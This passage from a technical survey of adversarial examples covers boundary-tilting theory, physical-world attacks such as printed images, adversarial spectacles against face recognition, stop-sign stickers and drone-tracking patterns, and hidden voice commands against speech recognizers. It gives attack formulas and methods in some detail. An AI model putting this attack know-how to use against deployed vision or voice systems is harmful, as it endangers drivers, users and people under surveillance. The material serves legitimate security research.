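Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, re-examined the algebra of the linear explanation, in which an attack on a linear classifier with $n$ inputs shifts its score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the mean weight size. They argued that the score, $w \cdot x$, is also a sum of $n$ terms, so if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as $n$ increases, the score grows just as fast as the shift and the ratio between them stays constant.

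They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and adding a little noise to both versions. A linear support vector machine got 2.7% of the digits wrong at either size. Making it misread 99% of them took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. In both cases this is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with 51 times as many inputs.

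The objection is right about these digits but not in general. The shift grows as $n$ because the attacker chooses every sign so that the terms add up. Nobody chooses the signs of the terms $w_i x_i$ in the original score. If most of them are positive, the score also grows as $n$, and the ratio is constant. If their signs vary independently, they mostly cancel, the score grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, and the ratio of shift to score grows as

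$$\frac{\varepsilon m n}{m \sqrt{n}} = \varepsilon \sqrt{n}.$$

With 51 times as many inputs, an attacker could then manage with changes about a seventh as large.

Enlarging an image of a digit cannot produce this second case. It replaces each pixel with about 51 near-copies, and the classifier learns an enlarged version of the same weights, so the sum repeats each of its old terms about 51 times. Apart from the added noise, the enlarged image contains no new information. A sharper camera would record new detail, which could add terms to the sum that differ from the old ones.

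Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the 2014 formula in a different way. Engineers normally start a network with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Putting this in place of $m$ gives a shift of

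$$\varepsilon \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times n = \varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

while the score stays about the same size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so an untrained network should be about seven times as vulnerable to changes of the same size per pixel.

They proved this for untrained networks of nearly all common designs. In their experiments, the effect persisted after both ordinary training and PGD training, and disappeared as they strengthened regularization (penalties that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely). The result for enlarged digits fits this pattern, because Tanay and Griffin regularized their classifier so strongly that, as they note, it was less accurate than it could have been.

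Dimension seems to matter, but less than the 2014 formula implies, and a well-regularized model can avoid its effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do not attribute the vulnerability to high resolution itself, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, which should make classification easier. They also found that vulnerability closely follows the average size of a network's loss gradient, which supports the part of the linear explanation that relies on first-order effects.

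### A problem without adversarial examples

The second objection is based on a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 pictures of each class. It learned weights near zero for the left half and equal weights for the right half, and it made no mistakes on new pictures.

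To bring a black picture to the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, which changes 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each, an L2 norm of about 35. Doubling that change turns the right half white, and the picture then really belongs to the other class. Small changes therefore can't fool this model, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

This disproves the claim in the 2014 paper's summary that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples. It is a weaker objection to the idea that linearity contributes to them, and Tanay and Griffin concede the task is very artificial. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard's 2015 theorem had already allowed for such cases. The theorem's limit, half the distance between the two classes' average images, is also about 35 here, and the classifier reaches it.

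Tanay and Griffin also argued that linear classifiers have a different problem from deep networks. The perturbation that fools logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s is easy to see, unlike the one that fools GoogLeNet, and it is meaningful because it looks much like the average 3 minus the average 7.

### How a boundary tilts

Tanay and Griffin proposed an alternative to the linear explanation. Natural images occupy a thin region of the input space, called the data manifold. A decision boundary can divide this region cleanly and still extend beyond it, where no training image constrains the boundary's direction. If the boundary leaves the manifold at a shallow angle, it stays close to the images, and a small step off the manifold crosses it. Theories proposed after 2017 developed the same idea.

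Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose that every picture has two values, $u$ and $v$. Pictures of one class have $u = 1$, pictures of the other have $u = -1$, and $v$ is 0 for all of them. Take a straight boundary through the origin whose weight vector is

$$w = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the boundary is vertical and passes midway between the classes. The nearest point on it to $(1, 0)$ is $(0, 0)$, which resembles both classes equally. As $\theta$ grows, the boundary tilts towards the horizontal line on which all the data lie. The picture $(1, 0)$ has a score of $\cos\theta$, so it stays on the correct side at any tilt below 90°, but its distance from the boundary approaches zero as the tilt nears 90°. At 80° the nearest point on the boundary is $(0.97, -0.17)$, which is almost the same as the original picture.

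Now suppose $v$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. A picture with $u = 1$ gets the wrong label only if $v$ falls below $-\cos\theta / \sin\theta$.

| Tilt $\theta$ | Distance from $(1, 0)$ to the boundary | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | none |
| 60° | 0.5 | practically none |
| 80° | 0.17 | practically none |
| 89° | 0.017 | 4% |

The first three classifiers have indistinguishable scores on a test set, although the third is six times as easy to fool as the first. Tanay and Griffin derived a formula for the share of labels that a tilt changes when the data are normally distributed. If the variance along the direction of tilt is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels.

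The 2014 formula $\varepsilon m n$ takes the weights as given. Tilting is consistent with it and describes how a classifier could end up with large weights that have almost no effect on ordinary images. At 80° the weight on $v$ is 0.98, but it hardly affects real pictures because they vary so little in $v$. An attacker can change $v$ and use the full weight.

### The deviation angle

To measure tilt in more dimensions, Tanay and Griffin compared each classifier with the nearest centroid classifier, which labels an image by whichever class average is closer. Its weight vector points from one class average to the other. The deviation angle $\theta$ is the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the classifier in question. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) they showed that, for two equally common classes, the average distance from an image to the boundary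 is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_{-1}\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the class averages and misclassified images count as negative distances. Without the cosine, this is the limit in Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard's theorem for classifiers without errors. The cosine gives the fraction of that limit that a particular classifier achieves.

The nearest centroid classifier has an angle of zero, but it is often not very accurate. Some deviation may be necessary to get the error down, and this is the basis for the division of adversarial examples into three types:

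- Type 0 affects the nearest centroid classifier itself. No linear classifier has a greater average distance.
- Type 1 affects classifiers that deviate no further than the most accurate linear classifier does. The vulnerability is the price of lower error.
- Type 2 affects classifiers that deviate further than that. The extra vulnerability brings no accuracy, since another classifier does at least as well with a smaller angle.

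Tanay and Griffin attributed type 2 to overfitting, and demonstrated this with a modified version of their half-noise task. They replaced 5% of the pictures in each class with pure noise, so no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new pictures. A regularized support vector machine ignored most of the pure-noise pictures and hardly tilted. Without regularization, it had to classify every training picture correctly, including about 500 of pure noise. In 10,000 dimensions some direction will separate even these, and the classifier tilted almost all the way towards it. The resulting perturbations were barely visible and looked like static, as GoogLeNet's do, although the classifier was linear. High dimension, which the first objection dismissed, does contribute here, because it leaves so much room to fit noise.

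They then trained support vector machines on MNIST 3s and 7s at seven regularization strengths. As regularization weakened, the deviation angle rose steadily from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle. The last column of the table below follows from the cosine formula.

| Linear classifier | Deviation, as a fraction of a right angle | Average distance, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged half-noise task, regularized | 0.032 | 99.9% |
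| Damaged half-noise task, not regularized | 0.97 | 5% |
| 3s and 7s, strongest regularization | 0.048 | 99.7% |
| 3s and 7s, weakest regularization | 0.92 | 13% |

Error on new digits was lowest at a middle setting. With the three weakest settings, error on the training digits approached zero while error on new digits rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting. At these settings the weights lay mostly along directions in which the digits vary little, as the theory predicts. They did not lie along directions with no variation, because tilting the boundary in those directions changes no labels and so cannot improve the fit.

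### Is overfitting the cause in deep networks?

Tanay and Griffin conjectured that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also of type 2, because the perturbations look like static in both cases. If so, overfitting would cause them, and the right kind of regularization might prevent them.

Their own last experiment makes this doubtful. They retrained the support vector machine on 3s and 7s after two standard kinds of preprocessing, choosing the regularization that gave the best performance. Pixelwise normalization, which rescales every pixel to the same variance, reduced the test error to 1.2% but produced a deviation of 0.95 of a right angle, more than any setting had without preprocessing. PCA whitening, which equalizes the variance along every principal direction of the data, gave a test error of 1.5% and a deviation of 1.00. After whitening, perturbations of size about $10^{-18}$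 changed the label.

This happens because both methods stretch the directions in which the data vary least. A small weight on a stretched direction corresponds to a large weight on the original pixels, so the penalty on weights no longer discourages tilting. Tanay and Griffin concluded that this kind of regularization works only on raw pixels. A deep network applies most of its weights to computed features, so it should have the same problem.

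These classifiers raise a further problem for the conjecture because they are extremely tilted but do well on new digits, so they have not overfitted in the ordinary sense. In the earlier experiments, tilt and overfitting had occurred together. The whitened classifier is also a poor model of a deep network, because random noise disrupts it as easily as an attack does.

There was already other evidence against the conjecture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that dropout and pretraining, which usually reduce overfitting, did not make networks much less vulnerable. Overfitting also does not easily explain transfer. Networks trained on different halves of MNIST would overfit to different accidents of their data, yet many of the enlarged adversarial examples of 2013 fooled both. Networks with random weights have not fitted any data, but Sabour and colleagues could manipulate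 their representations, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that such networks are vulnerable before any training.

Some later results favour the conjecture. In 2018 Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with two strengths of weight decay. The stronger weight decay reduced the test error from 1.6% to 1.2% and made the perturbations needed to fool the network larger and easier for a person to interpret. But they found that weight decay helped less as models became more nonlinear, and they thought a real solution would need new ideas.

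Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradients of a network differ greatly in size between its training images and new ones. This looks like a form of overfitting in which the network becomes stable only at the points it has seen. They also found that continuing to train a network after its training loss stops falling can slightly raise its accuracy on new images, but makes it much easier to fool. Ordinary overfitting would lower that accuracy. Under the 2016 classification, vulnerability that comes with better accuracy would be closer to type 1 than to type 2.

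## 2016: adversarial images that survive printing and photography

In all these experiments, the attacker fed the altered pixel values straight into the network. Someone trying to fool a camera in a car or at a door can only change what is in front of the lens, and the camera then produces its own pixel values. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (July 2016), Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to a network. Many of the images still fooled it, but the attack that worked best on image files lost the most effectiveness when its images were printed and photographed.

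### Why a sensor might undo the attack

A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera adds blur and noise. The light varies, and the pixels of the photograph don't line up with those of the original file. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured part of this distortion in *Accessorize to a Crime*, while designing an attack on face recognition. Digital changes to a whole face averaged only 1.7 brightness levels per pixel and fooled the network every time. Printing and scanning a perturbation altered its pixels by 22.9 levels on average. The researchers thought changes as small as the digital ones were unlikely to work outside a computer.

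If the printing error were purely random, this comparison would exaggerate the danger to the perturbation. By the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, random noise moves a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels along any one direction by only about 1/390 of the noise's length. Even noise more than ten times as long as the perturbation would typically cancel only a few percent of the perturbation. Systematic errors matter more. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it wipes out a pattern that raises one pixel and lowers the next. Misalignment can also do harm, since Luo's group had found in 2015 that cropping a picture undoes the smallest perturbations.

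### Two attacks in many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM, the one-step attack of 2014, with two iterative attacks. The basic iterative method repeats the FGSM step with a small step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N, y))\big\}.$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $y$ is the true class, and the clipping function keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and between 0 and 255. The researchers set $\alpha$ to one brightness level and took 20 steps for $\varepsilon = 16$.

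The least-likely-class method is a targeted attack. It finds the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image, $y_{LL} = \arg\min_y p(y \mid x)$, and moves towards it:

$$x_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_N - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N, y_{LL}))\big\}.$$

The sign in front of $\alpha$ is now negative because the attacker wants to lower the loss for the target class. This class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the network classify a dog as an airplane.

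Kurakin and colleagues first ran all three attacks on image files, using the network Inception v3 and 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Raising $\varepsilon$ as far as 32 made FGSM little more effective, while the least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most pictures even at small values of $\varepsilon$. For the printed images, they kept $\varepsilon$ at or below 16, a change that people notice only as slight noise, if at all.

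### From paper to photograph

They printed pairs of clean and altered pictures at 600 dots per inch, on sheets with a QR code in each corner, and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone. They held the phone roughly facing the page under ordinary indoor light, and deliberately did not control the exact angle, distance and lighting. Software located the QR codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each picture at its original size. If the software missed a code, the researchers discarded the whole photograph. This typically removed 3–6% of the pictures and never more than 10%.

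Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested each combination of attack and $\varepsilon$ on two sets of 102 pictures. They drew the first set at random. The second, "prefiltered" set contained only pictures whose clean file the network labelled correctly and whose altered file it labelled wrongly, with a confidence of at least 80%. The prefiltered set represents an attacker who can choose the picture and try the attack on a copy of the model before printing.

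To measure how many adversarial examples a transformation $T$ undoes, they defined the destruction rate:

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(x^k)\,\big(1 - C(x^k_{\text{adv}})\big)\,C\big(T(x^k_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\sum_k C(x^k)\,\big(1 - C(x^k_{\text{adv}})\big)}.$$

$C$ is 1 if the network labels an image correctly and 0 if it does not. The denominator is the number of successful digital attacks, meaning pictures that the network labels correctly when clean and incorrectly when altered. The numerator is the number of these altered pictures that it labels correctly after $T$, which here means printing, photographing and cropping. The table gives the network's accuracy at $\varepsilon = 16$.

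| Attack and set of pictures | Clean file | Altered file | Clean photo | Altered photo | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, random | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class, random | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| FGSM, prefiltered | 100% | 0% | 81.8% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative, prefiltered | 100% | 0% | 93.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
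| Least likely class, prefiltered | 100% | 0% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that an attacker who uses FGSM at this strength can expect the network to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs. But the network also misclassified a fifth of the clean photographs. On the random pictures, photography alone lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 79.8%, and FGSM lowered it by another 43 percentage points. Beyond the effect of photography, the basic iterative method lowered accuracy by 24 points and the least-likely-class method by 11. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the attack's effect falls to 11 points for FGSM and 3 for the least-likely-class method, which is three pictures in a sample of about 100.

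The destruction rate has a similar weakness. If the camera alone would have made the network misclassify an image, the formula counts the attack as surviving. The rate therefore understates how many perturbations stopped working, especially where the network also did badly on photographs of unperturbed images.

### Why the stronger attack did worse on paper

When the network received the image files directly, the least-likely-class method reduced its accuracy to 1.0%, compared with 36.3% for FGSM. On photographs of the printed images, FGSM reduced accuracy more. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the kind of perturbation each attack produces. FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in one rough direction. The iterative attacks make finer changes, often smaller than $\varepsilon$, and each new gradient fits these changes more closely to the shape of the loss around one exact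 image. A photograph differs slightly from that image, so the changes may no longer fit.

The prefiltered pictures support this. Their destruction rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method, even though one would expect attacks that fooled the network with high confidence to withstand photography better. The iterative attacks seem to have reached their high confidence through details too fine to survive the camera.

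The gap between 5.1% and 87.5% probably overstates the difference between the methods, because the filter selected different pictures for each. The filtered FGSM set contains only pictures that a crude attack can turn into confident mistakes. These pictures seem to be fragile in general, since the network misclassified 18% of their clean photographs, compared with 4% in the least-likely-class set. The random sets allow a fairer comparison, and FGSM still did much better on them.

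To find out which part of the printing and photographing process undid the adversarial effect, the researchers applied simple transformations to 1,000 altered images at $\varepsilon = 16$. Changes in brightness and contrast, which preserve the pattern of differences between pixels, undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80–90% of the examples from the iterative attacks. None of the transformations undid every example.

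Kurakin and colleagues also held printed pictures in front of a phone running TensorFlow's camera demo app, which uses a different network. The app recognized a clean picture of a washer but mislabelled the altered versions. This shows that a printed example can transfer to another model, but they tested only a few pictures and reported no success rate.

The 2016 researchers had not adjusted their attacks for the printer or the camera, so they regarded their results as a lower limit on what an attacker could do. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a later test with six ImageNet pictures, an iPhone 13 Pro and the same range of $\varepsilon$. Printing destroyed the perturbations from both ordinary FGSM and PGD, the iterative attack of 2017, so FGSM's success in 2016 may have depended partly on the equipment. When the attacks computed their loss from the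 network's predictions for the physical version of the picture, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, but the same attacks did poorly on the original files.

### Printed spectacles

In October 2016, Sharif and colleagues published an attack designed to be printed from the start. They changed only the pixels of a pair of spectacle frames, about 6.5% of the picture, but could give them any colour, whereas Kurakin's group had changed every pixel a little. The frames are visible but look like an odd fashion choice, and the changes are far larger than the errors that printing introduces.

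To make the network take the wearer for a target person $t$, they looked for a colouring $r$ of the frames that minimizes

$$\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}(x + r, t)\Big) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r).$$

$X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer in slightly different poses, so the colouring has to work on all of them. At each step the program shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, since real glasses slip. $TV$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and keeping it low produces smooth patches that a camera can capture. $NPS$, the non-printability score, is low for colours that the printer can reproduce. The researchers found those colours by printing a palette, photographing it and reducing the photographed colours to 30 representative shades. A finished pair of paper frames cost about 22 cents.

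Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer wore the eyeglass frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They had trained one network to recognize ten people and another to recognize 143. In "dodging", where any wrong name will do, they succeeded in 97–100% of photographs, except that Sharif could not dodge the ten-person network until he used bigger frames, which worked 80% of the time. Attempts to impersonate a particular person had mixed results. The last column counts only answers confident enough for a realistic access system to accept.

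| Network | Wearer and target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer as Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula as Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif as Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer as John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula as Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Sharif as Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

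The researchers suspect that Sharif had trouble dodging because he was the only person in the smaller network's training set who wore glasses, so the network associated glasses with him. If so, any glasses would have helped Bhagavatula impersonate Sharif. None of the photo sessions used ordinarily coloured frames, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of wearing glasses. In a digital test on the commercial service Face++, randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition in several pictures. The perfect impersonations of Malkovich and Daly are better evidence that the pattern matters, because ordinary glasses are very unlikely to make a network mistake someone for one chosen person out of 143.

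The group also succeeded in all four impersonation attempts on Face++ without access to the model, using an average of 25 to 134 queries each, but only by editing image files.

### Stop signs at two distances

Both groups had photographed their targets from nearly fixed positions, while a car's camera views a road sign from many distances and angles. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that this variation makes the attacks harmless on the road. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, which finds and labels the objects in a scene. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to simulate a full-sized sign a few metres away. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected.

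| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Basic iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved detection at the shorter distance and made no difference at the longer one. Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works only within a small range of distances, so a car that keeps taking pictures as it approaches will get most of them right.

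The detector missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, however, so an attack could cause few additional misses. In a second test, on a sign classifier, FGSM became more effective with distance. At 0.5 metres, accuracy was 67% on clean signs and 47% on attacked ones; at 1.5 metres, it was 30% and 7%. Lu and colleagues explained that FGSM's perturbation was coarser and so easier to make out from further away. Their title claims much more than these results support, because they tried no attack designed to work at more than one distance.

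### Optimizing over viewpoints

Athalye (2017) replied for OpenAI within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Inception v3 labelled one adversarial picture of a cat "desktop computer", but labelled it "tabby cat" again when it was enlarged by a factor of 1.002. However, an attacker who knows that the scale will vary can search for an image that works across a range of scales. The post showed a cat picture that stayed adversarial under random changes of scale, and another that also withstood rotation, shifts and noise.

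Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a general method called expectation over transformation. In place of one image, the attacker considers a whole distribution $T$ of transformations $t$ that the picture may undergo, and looks for the $x'$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\,\|LAB(t(x')) - LAB(t(x))\|_2\Big].$$

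The first term is the average log-probability of the target class $y_t$. The second penalizes visible change, measured after the transformation in LAB, a colour space where distances roughly match what people perceive. At each step the program draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient through each and averages the results. Sharif used a simple version of the same idea by moving the spectacles slightly during optimization.

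On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random target classes, the altered pictures received the target label under 96.4% of random transformations. The method extends to solid objects because, for a fixed pose, each pixel of a computer-rendered view is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface pattern plus a constant, so the gradient can be computed through the rendering. Athalye and colleagues made a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in 2. It labelled their printed baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and "baseball" in 10. Robustness to a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation.

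In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues returned to the stop sign. Their method also averages the loss over many views, but it includes real photographs of the sign because simulated changes can miss physical effects. It confines the perturbation to a mask on the sign, since an attacker cannot repaint the background, and uses Sharif's printability score. One mask produced a few black and white stickers that look like graffiti.

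In the laboratory, a classifier of American road signs classified the stickered stop sign as a "Speed Limit 45" sign in all 15 combinations of angle and distance, at distances from 5 to 40 feet. It did the same in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video taken from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. Stickers shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" worked in 10 of the 15 positions. The classifier's confidence was often low. In one view it gave the speed limit sign 37% and the stop sign 31%. The researchers had cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With more random crops, the rate of "Speed Limit 45" answers fell to 70%, though 90% of the answers were still wrong.

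A second paper from Illinois, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), mainly criticized the cropping. Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the stickered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping and resizing a sign removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself and never frames it exactly, so a perturbation would also have to work at many positions within the frame.

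This is a sound criticism of the experiment, but the stickers had been made to fool a small classifier, so the test showed only that they did not transfer to two very different models. Lu and colleagues also found it puzzling that a network's errors line up neatly enough for one pattern to fool it from a whole range of viewpoints. They pictured the errors as "bubbles" or "tubes" running through the space of images. This is much less puzzling if errors fill broad regions beyond a nearby boundary, as most of the measurements of 2015 and 2016 suggest.

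The following year, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked YOLO, a detector that divides a scene into 361 cells and considers five boxes in each. The attack varies the size and position of a simulated stop sign and lowers the highest stop-sign probability in any box until it falls below the detection threshold. YOLO missed a sign with stickers in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign worked in 72.5% of outdoor frames, and in 40.2% when the researchers ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. In drive-by tests, Faster R-CNN also mistook the stop signs from *ShapeShifter* (2018) for other objects that the attackers had chosen. Detectors could therefore be fooled after all, but only with changes that anyone can see.

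### Cars, drones and face scanners in use

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested five published attacks on a complete driving system. The attacks fooled the detector about 45% of the time on average, but none made the car run a stop sign at normal speeds. They were weakest at close range. In one case, YOLO still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the car had to brake. The car acts on multiple frames, and its tracking software needs detections in only some of them to keep tracking a sign.

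Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three attacks meant to hide signs, including the 2017 stickers, on four recent car models sold in the United States. Of 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, which both hid the stop sign from the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers report an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models.

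Wang and colleagues found one possible reason. Three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, even if it was visible for one second and then disappeared for a minute. An attack must therefore succeed at every moment of the approach to hide a sign from such a car, but only once to make it detect a sign that isn't there. If an attack had a 50% chance of success at each of ten independent moments, it would hide a sign in about one of 1,000 approaches and create a false detection in all but about one. However, memory cannot explain most of the attack failures in this test, because every attack failed on the one car without memory, and the only car that the attacks fooled had memory. Poor transfer to unknown models is at least as likely a cause.

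Later results fit the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or street art but are classified by a car as a stop sign or speed limit. The patterns succeeded 83.3% of the time across varied distances, angles and lighting, and 97% of the time on the sign-recognition systems of two production vehicle brands. They are closer to the fooling images of 2014 than to slightly altered photographs, because there is no real sign underneath. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still calls for tests on complete vehicles, because an attack that defeats the detector can leave the car's behaviour unchanged.

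Drones that follow a person have proved easier to mislead. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella whose printed pattern makes the tracking software lock onto a small part of the umbrella. The software then estimates that the target is too far away, so the drone flies closer. The attack worked on all three consumer drones tested and required no access to their software. Two of the drones crashed, and the researchers caught the third with a net gun.

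The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) finds that flat accessories such as printed spectacles work less well against commercial face recognition systems, partly because anti-spoofing checks can detect them. Three-dimensional printed shapes have done better, evading four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) reports that tests on commercial cameras are still rare. It describes an attack that uses a phone screen instead of a printout. The attacker uploads a portrait, receives a personal adversarial pattern and holds up the phone to show the pattern to the camera.

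## 2015 to 2018: from images to speech recognition

In an attack on a voice assistant, as in one on a camera, the signal has to cross a room before it reaches the model. The first attacks on speech recognition, in 2015 and 2016, played harsh noises through loudspeakers. Phones recognized these noises as commands, but most people could not understand them. Attacks that slightly changed real speech and music followed in 2017 and 2018, and one of them was also a test of the linear explanation outside images.

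### From samples to sentences

Digital audio is a list of air-pressure measurements, called samples, taken at successive instants. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech recognition, a five-second clip is a point in a space of 80,000 dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about twice as many dimensions.

An image classifier usually works directly on the pixels. Most speech recognizers of the time first put the samples through a fixed calculation, which Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, describe step by step. It cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and groups the frequencies on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

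$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right),$$

where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. The range from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers 1,000 mels, but the range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz covers only 138, so the calculation keeps much less detail at high frequencies. It then takes logarithms and compresses each frame into a few coefficients. This step discards information, so many different sounds produce nearly the same features.

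A model then reads the frames in order. In older systems this was a hidden Markov model, which steps through a sequence of speech sounds. Newer systems used recurrent networks, which carry information from earlier frames forward to later ones. The output is a sentence, not one label from a fixed list. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, explain how this works in DeepSpeech, an open-source recurrent network. For each of 50 frames a second, it gives a probability to every letter, to the space and to a special blank. To get text, one merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. With three frames, and a hyphen for the blank, the sequences "aab", "abb", "ab-", "a-b" and "-ab" all become "ab". The probability of a phrase $p$ is the sum over all the sequences $\pi$ that reduce to it:

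$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i},$$

where $y^i_c$ is the probability of character $c$ in frame $i$. The negative logarithm of this sum is the CTC loss (short for connectionist temporal classification). It does the job that cross-entropy does for images, and an attacker can follow its gradient back to the individual samples.

### Commands that people hear as noise

Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), asked whether a phone could recognize a command in a sound that its owner would hear as noise. The title refers to a known error in which Google's assistant often mistook the spoken words "cocaine noodles" for its activation phrase, "OK Google". Their method exploits the information lost when a recognizer reduces audio to features. They computed the features of a spoken command and converted them back into sound. The result keeps what the recognizer needs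 but loses much of what people use to understand speech. An attacker can find working versions by trial and error, without knowing the model that processes the features.

They selected candidates by ear, preferring those that listeners found hard to understand, and played them to a Samsung phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers in a quiet room. Every selected command worked. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the ordinary "OK Google" perfectly, while the typical transcription of the mangled version was almost entirely wrong. Longer commands were easier to guess because they gave listeners more context. More people recognized Facebook's address than that of the less popular webcomic xkcd.

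In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues tested the method under harder conditions. They put an iPhone and a Samsung phone about three metres from the loudspeakers and added recorded background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. Paid listeners transcribed the same commands online.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, obfuscated | People, normal | People, obfuscated |
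|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

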